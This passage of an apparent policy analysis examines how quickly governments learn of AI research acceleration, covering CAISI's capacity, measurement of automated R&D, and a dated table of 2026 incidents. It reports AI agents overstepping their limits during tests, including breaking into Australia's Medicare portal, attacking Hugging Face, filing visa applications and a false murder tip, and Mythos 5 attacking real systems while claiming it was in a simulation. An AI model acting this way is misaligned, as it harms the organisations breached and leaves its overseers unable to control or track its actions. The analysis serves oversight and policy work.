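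Anthropic is one of the labs that volunteer such figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its R&D in August with only high-level supervision. Its staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, but the company thought the model had less than doubled the pace of progress. An official preparing a briefing could honestly cite any of these figures, but each would give a very different impression of how far automation had gone.

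Anthropic used its own models to rate the work behind the 26% figure. A model might miss the same problems as the system it is rating, or rate that system's work too highly. To check the rating, CAISI could draw 400 pieces of work at random and have people rate them independently, with a sampling error of only about four percentage points either way. At an hour each, this would take one person ten weeks. But an hour may be too little to judge a piece of frontier research, the rater would have to be a capable researcher, and the lab would have to let CAISI draw the sample itself.

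Even an exact figure wouldn't give the speed of research. If AI instantly does a share *s* of a fixed amount of research and people do the rest at their usual pace, the work goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. At 26%, that is only 1.35 times as fast. An error of five percentage points in the rating, in either direction, gives a range of 1.27 to 1.45, which would hardly change anyone's policy. At 90%, the work goes ten times as fast, and the same error gives a range of 6.7 to 20.

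The formula is crude, because AI can run experiments that people would never have attempted and a shortage of computing power can slow the whole lab. But it shows why a measurement method that is good enough today could fail close to full automation, when officials would need it most.

Independent tests have a similar problem. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, so these tasks can't reliably distinguish a model that can do two days' work from one that can do a month's, a difference of more than three doublings. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research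 projects by mid-2028. By then, testers would need much longer tasks and people to work out what a correct answer looks like.

Testing a model also takes more work than reading off a score. IFP points out that a model's performance depends on the tools and instructions around it, so evaluators have to experiment to find out what it can do. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or the question was faulty. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on tasks as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking.

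If CAISI's spending followed IFP's proportions, it would have about $1 million a year for computing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computing facilities. The centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

Research automation is also missing from CAISI's stated priorities. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: the spread of AI through the US economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testers could still study automated research under some of these headings. The 2027 budget request comes closer to including it. NIST (2026) told its advisers in June that the request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million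 to $28 million, partly to assess "the state of AI progress".

### Getting the finding to people who can act

If CAISI's testers confirmed that research at the lab had tripled in speed, they would still have to explain it to people who don't read technical reports. IFP found that policymakers rarely receive briefings on frontier AI because the government has too few experts to give them, and that the briefings they do get tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Such a briefing might mention that AI is helping with research but leave out how much faster the research is going, which determines how long officials have to respond.

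Few of the senior people involved have tested a model themselves. The Associated Press notes that President Trump's first two AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had made their careers in technology investment rather than in evaluating models. Politico's list of officials who shaped the first response to Mythos, repeated in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, included the national cyber director, the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce, and the White House staff secretary. Such people can make good decisions about AI if someone they trust explains it to them.

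CAISI has struggled to fill that role, and the rapid turnover of its directors has probably made it harder. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the White House left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, although the Commerce Department took part.

In October the administration decided to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They were to report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. The move could shorten the delay before the president understands a test result, but it could also leave CAISI, which has a staff of 33,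 with fewer senior people to produce the results.

Congress has lost much of its access to these explanations. By 9 June, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Later that month, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross asking them to let the work continue and to publish as much as possible. He praised the NSA's expertise but wanted the agency to work alongside CAISI. Without CAISI's published findings, members of Congress who read no classified material would depend on the labs' own accounts.

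CAISI lacks the legal authority to act on its findings. No statute sets out its responsibilities, and Transformer doubts that more money alone would give it the authority to do its job. But other officials can act quickly. In June the government blocked two of Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was satisfied that the company had dealt with the security concerns.

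Slowing a lab's internal research would be harder than blocking a product, because officials would have to decide which work to stop and then confirm that the lab had stopped it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments plan in advance with data centre operators how to pause particular research workloads, since research could accelerate faster than officials can write new rules. They also warn that a government could abuse this power by slowing every lab except a favoured one.

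### How long recognition takes

The best evidence on how long officials take to recognize AI progress comes from hacking. IFP writes that the government had more than a year of warning that AI was close to carrying out large cyberattacks on its own, and was still largely unprepared for Mythos. Within days of Mythos's release, the White House had hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Even then, recognition in one office did not spread to the others, as CISA's lack of access shows.

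Officials can also accept that there is a problem and fail to fix it. In January 2026 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House subcommittee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI has also asked for more money for it. Yet in November, ten months after Kratsios's testimony, the Associated Press still gave its budget as $10 million. In that time, a lab with a progress multiplier of 3 would have made two and a half years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

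Wasil and colleagues describe a subtler kind of delay. In their scenario, one generation of AI makes a lab's research two to three times faster, and early estimates for the next put the figure at ten. National security officials know about intelligence explosions and don't dismiss the idea, but they rank it below China and AI weapons. Though fictional, this is a believable account of how busy officials treat a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. At the tenfold rate, the lab would make ten months of ordinary progress in each month that officials put off acting on the warning.

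Wasil and colleagues want the government to agree in advance on what would trigger an emergency plan, and to rehearse the response. A trigger might be a lab's report that its multiplier had passed 3, confirmed by an outside tester. Officials would then have to justify ignoring the evidence, rather than argue for it to be considered. When the paper came out in 2024, the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI-related risk.

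Exercises could measure recognition delay directly. Organisers could give a group of officials the January report from the imaginary lab and record when they asked for the underlying data, when they told the president and what they recommended. Chan and colleagues recommend war games about an intelligence explosion and point to existing exercises by the AI Futures Project and the research organisation RAND. The results would probably be too optimistic, because participants know that something important is about to happen and have set aside time for it, whereas a real report would arrive on an ordinary working day.

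### Can agencies borrow the expertise?

A small agency doesn't have to employ everyone it needs, and 33 people could achieve a lot with the right partners. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites outside experts to join as employees or guest researchers. Other agencies can lend staff or pay CAISI to run tests. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark it made through a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. Once a good test exists, many agencies can use it.

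IFP thinks staff loans would help but would not be enough for even a limited version of the centre, which it estimates would cost $26 million a year. Borrowing experts on research automation is also awkward, because the people who understand it best work at the labs or recently did. Reports suggested that the administration forced Collin Burns out as CAISI's director within a week because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute. An administration that distrusts former lab employees will have trouble finding replacements who know as much. Independent evaluators have fewer ties to the labs, but the Associated Press points out that the labs can limit their access or stop using them.

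Outside experts also can't replace access to the lab. Chan and colleagues suggest embedding auditors or supervisors in some AI companies, and compare this with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants. A few good people who saw the newest model every week might learn more than a large office that read quarterly summaries, so budgets alone are a poor guide to how much a government could understand.

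Officials may also be able to recognise some dangers without much expertise. They did not need to understand how Mythos worked to see that software able to find unknown flaws in major operating systems was a security problem. A model that good at code is probably useful for AI research as well, so alarm about hacking could lead officials to ask the right questions about research. If they had made regular testing of internal models a condition of continued cooperation, they might have had the figures on research speed before they realised they needed them.

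That argument is fairly strong for noticing that a model is powerful, but weaker for noticing that progress is accelerating. A demonstration shows what a model can do on one day, while detecting acceleration requires comparing several models over time. CAISI could make that comparison without relying on the lab's figures if it received each new internal model and tested it on the same difficult tasks. The classified tests that the June order requires measure hacking, so an official could understand every result and still not know how much of the lab's research the model was doing.

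## How long governments waited to be told in 2026

In *AI 2027*, the White House learns of each powerful new model within about two months. The best-dated evidence of real delays comes from accidents. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google admitted that their models had entered or misused real computer systems during tests, and a few cases have enough dates to show who waited and for how long.

Dates in the table are in 2026 unless they include another year. A blank cell means the date is missing, not that the lab told nobody.

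| Case | Happened | Lab noticed | Lab told a government | Public learned | Government's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: breach by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | After 24 July | | 9 September | |
| Anthropic: breaches of three organisations | From April | 24 July | | 30 July | |
| Google: Gemini in three companies' systems | May | | | By late September | |
| Anthropic: one visa application | May | | 8 October | 9 October | 130–160 days |
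| Anthropic: 19 visa applications | August 2025 or August 2026 | | 8 October | 9 October | 403–433 days, or 38–68 |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 83 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | |
| Anthropic: false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 81 days |
| OpenAI: German wiki | | | By 7 September | By 7 September | |

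Only the Medicare break-in and the false murder tip have a date for every step. The tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks and carried them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted an invented tip. *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (Hindustan Times) reports that Anthropic found the submission after 72 days and told the police nine days later. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip because the website had marked it as spam.

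The visa applications are harder to date. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts 19 of the 20 in August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts them in August 2026. Anthropic contacted the State Department on 8 October, so the department waited either about two months at most or more than 13 months to be told. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported the story the next day. The department processed none of the applications.

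### The Medicare break-in

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and found that it could run commands on the server without an account or password. It read some of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent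 had reached patients' records.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June. OpenAI's email of 10 September came 83 days after the break-in, using Australian dates for both. Counting from 18 June gives 84 days because that is the American date of the break-in, while 10 September is the Australian date of the email.

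| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in until OpenAI recorded it internally | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most |
| OpenAI's record until its email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days at least |
| Email until the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |
| Prime minister's office until the public heard | 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

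OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August, so it may have noticed the incident somewhat earlier. That would shorten the detection delay and lengthen the reporting delay by the same amount.

The email went to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia saw it until a daily check about 36 hours later, and the agency's staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. That day they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The news took four more days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which would have been an obvious body to judge what the agent had done.

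The reporting delay was therefore 29 days for Services Australia and 38 for the prime minister's office. On 10 September the government had only an unread email, so it would be misleading to say that Australia knew on that date.

More senior contacts didn't help. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then, the incident had been on file with OpenAI's security team for roughly three weeks. Altman may not have known about it, which would mean that a lab can hold important information its chief executive is unaware of and so cannot pass on.

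SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Albanese complained to Altman that the company had taken "way too long", and that he called the way it notified the government unacceptable. In OpenAI's defence, it found the break-in by reviewing billions of agent runs, and its email offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But a public inbox, though reasonable for reporting an ordinary software flaw, was a poor choice for telling a government that an AI agent had already used the flaw to break into its server.

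No Australian law set a deadline for AI companies to report breaches to the government. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting was voluntary, and both said they would welcome a legal duty, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. They include compulsory reporting within a time limit, which the government had not yet set, and some protection from penalties for companies that report on time.

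A reporting deadline would have helped less than the prime minister's complaint suggests. If OpenAI had first noticed the break-in on 12 August and had 15 days to report it, as California allows for critical safety incidents, the email would have been due on 27 August, 69 days after the event instead of 83. New York's 72-hour limit would have cut the delay to 57 days. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days it took OpenAI to notice the break-in.

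### Labs that didn't know

Detection took longer than reporting in every case with dates for both. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip and nine to report it. It found three earlier breaches in a single day, but the oldest dated from April, at least 85 days before. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company and Irregular, the firm that ran the tests with it, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the models could access the internet. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after finding the breaches. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

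That search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The break-in went unnoticed for at least 174 days. Anthropic disclosed this fourth case on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and said that a wider search of 481 million transcripts had found no others. If the table had been compiled in August, it would have dated Anthropic's first breach to April instead of January.

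Most scenarios give their labs much better information. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain catches the theft of Agent-2 as it happens. If the company had needed 54 days to notice, as OpenAI may have in the Medicare case, it would have made five to seven months of ordinary algorithmic progress before then, at a progress multiplier of 3 to 4. Even if OpenBrain had been completely honest with the president, it could not have told him about the theft during that time, because it would not have known about it.

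The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scenario, because a lab should guard its model weights more closely than it monitors outgoing traffic from thousands of tests. But the better-guarded systems in these stories also contain cleverer AIs. The three-company race and the Diplomacy scenario, in which labs miss a theft and a set of backdoors, look more realistic on this point than *AI 2027*.

A lab can also find an incident promptly and misjudge it. On 30 July Anthropic considered its three breaches closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In one, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and it ran on 15 real systems. The model had argued in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation. After studying the case further, Anthropic concluded that the model had clear evidence of being on the real internet and that its actions were consistent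 with knowing this. Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited the transcript to make the simulation less believable.

This reassessment took about six weeks. A briefing at the end of July could honestly have described Mythos 5 as a confused model in a badly configured test, and officials who accepted that account would have been out of date by September. The three delays in the first section include recognition time only from when officials are told, so they leave out the time labs need to recognise what happened.

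### One victim noticed

The Hugging Face attack had the shortest detection delay in the table, and Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers on 20 July. Fortune (2026) lists the week OpenAI took to find out among the main findings of OpenAI's technical report.

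Most of the other cases came to light because of the Hugging Face case. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, and Anthropic responded two days later by starting a search of its own records. OpenAI also began a wider review, partly because of the Hugging Face case, and found the Medicare break-in. Anthropic extended its search from hacking tests to any test in which Claude could have reached the internet, and this wider search found most of the cases it reported in October. Several cases in the table might still be unknown if Hugging Face, like the other victims, had failed to notice what happened.

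Anthropic also looked for the worst incidents first and moved on to minor ones when it found no more that were as serious. This partly explains the long waits over the visa forms and the murder tip, neither of which did much damage. Those waits are not good evidence that Anthropic would take 81 days to report a serious attack.

Records are least complete for the incidents that companies have described least. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a test in May. It counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such an intrusion in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents hijacked, but would not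 say when it received the report. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the European deadline.

Asking a company directly doesn't always work either. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

### New models

A lab may not notice that its agent has broken into a website, but it knows which models its staff are using and can decide how long to wait before disclosing a new one.

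Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest dates. Anthropic's staff had it for 42 days, from 24 February to 7 April, before Anthropic announced it publicly and briefed governments. Anthropic estimated that the model less than doubled the pace of progress, so the delay hid less than three months' worth of progress at the ordinary pace.

On 7 August, the company publicly warned that it could not rule out GPT-6 Astra having reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI also paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, so staff were already using Astra by then. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days later. Internal use could have started long before August, so the time between first use and release was at least 27 days. The warning also doesn't show when OpenAI briefed officials.

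It is even harder to tell how long governments waited to learn about the company's mathematics model. In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. The manuscripts showed that the model could do long mathematical research by then, but not when it first could. Officials who learned about it from them would not know how much earlier it had begun helping OpenAI's own researchers.

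The 42 days for Mythos Preview is much shorter than Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months, while OpenAI's six months with GPT-4 is in the middle of that range. Astra and the mathematics model don't yet count as evidence for or against the guess, because it isn't known when their internal use began.

The delays in disclosing the accidents fit Kokotajlo's range better, but only by coincidence. The public heard about the Medicare break-in after 97 days and about Anthropic's January breach after seven or eight months. Kokotajlo was estimating how long labs keep quiet about something they know, and for most of those months OpenAI and Anthropic did not know about the accidents.

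Once a model is public, officials can respond much faster. *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the June ban on foreign access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, came three days after their launch. According to Anthropic, the ban covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States, so it also restricted internal use. But officials were reacting to a launch, and they may have been studying the models for some time before it.

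### Why an average would mislead

The two exact waits in the table are 81 and 83 days, or roughly 12 weeks, but both come from cases where the wait has ended. If a lab's agent broke into a system in June and nobody had discovered it by December, the wait would already be longer than five months and still growing, and no table would include the case. Leaving out such cases makes the typical delay before governments hear about trouble inside a lab look shorter than it is. This can't be corrected because nobody knows how many such cases there are.

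The table also omits nearly everything that matters most in a takeoff, because research progress has no outside victim who would notice it. The reviews from July to October looked for models that had accessed systems they shouldn't have, so they would have missed a model that stayed inside the company and made its researchers three times faster.

Accidents sometimes reveal an internal model. One of Anthropic's three breaches involved a research prototype that the company did not plan to release generally. The prototype had scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broken into one of them, so Anthropic mentioned it in a footnote to its 30 July report and added that it routinely tests such prototypes.
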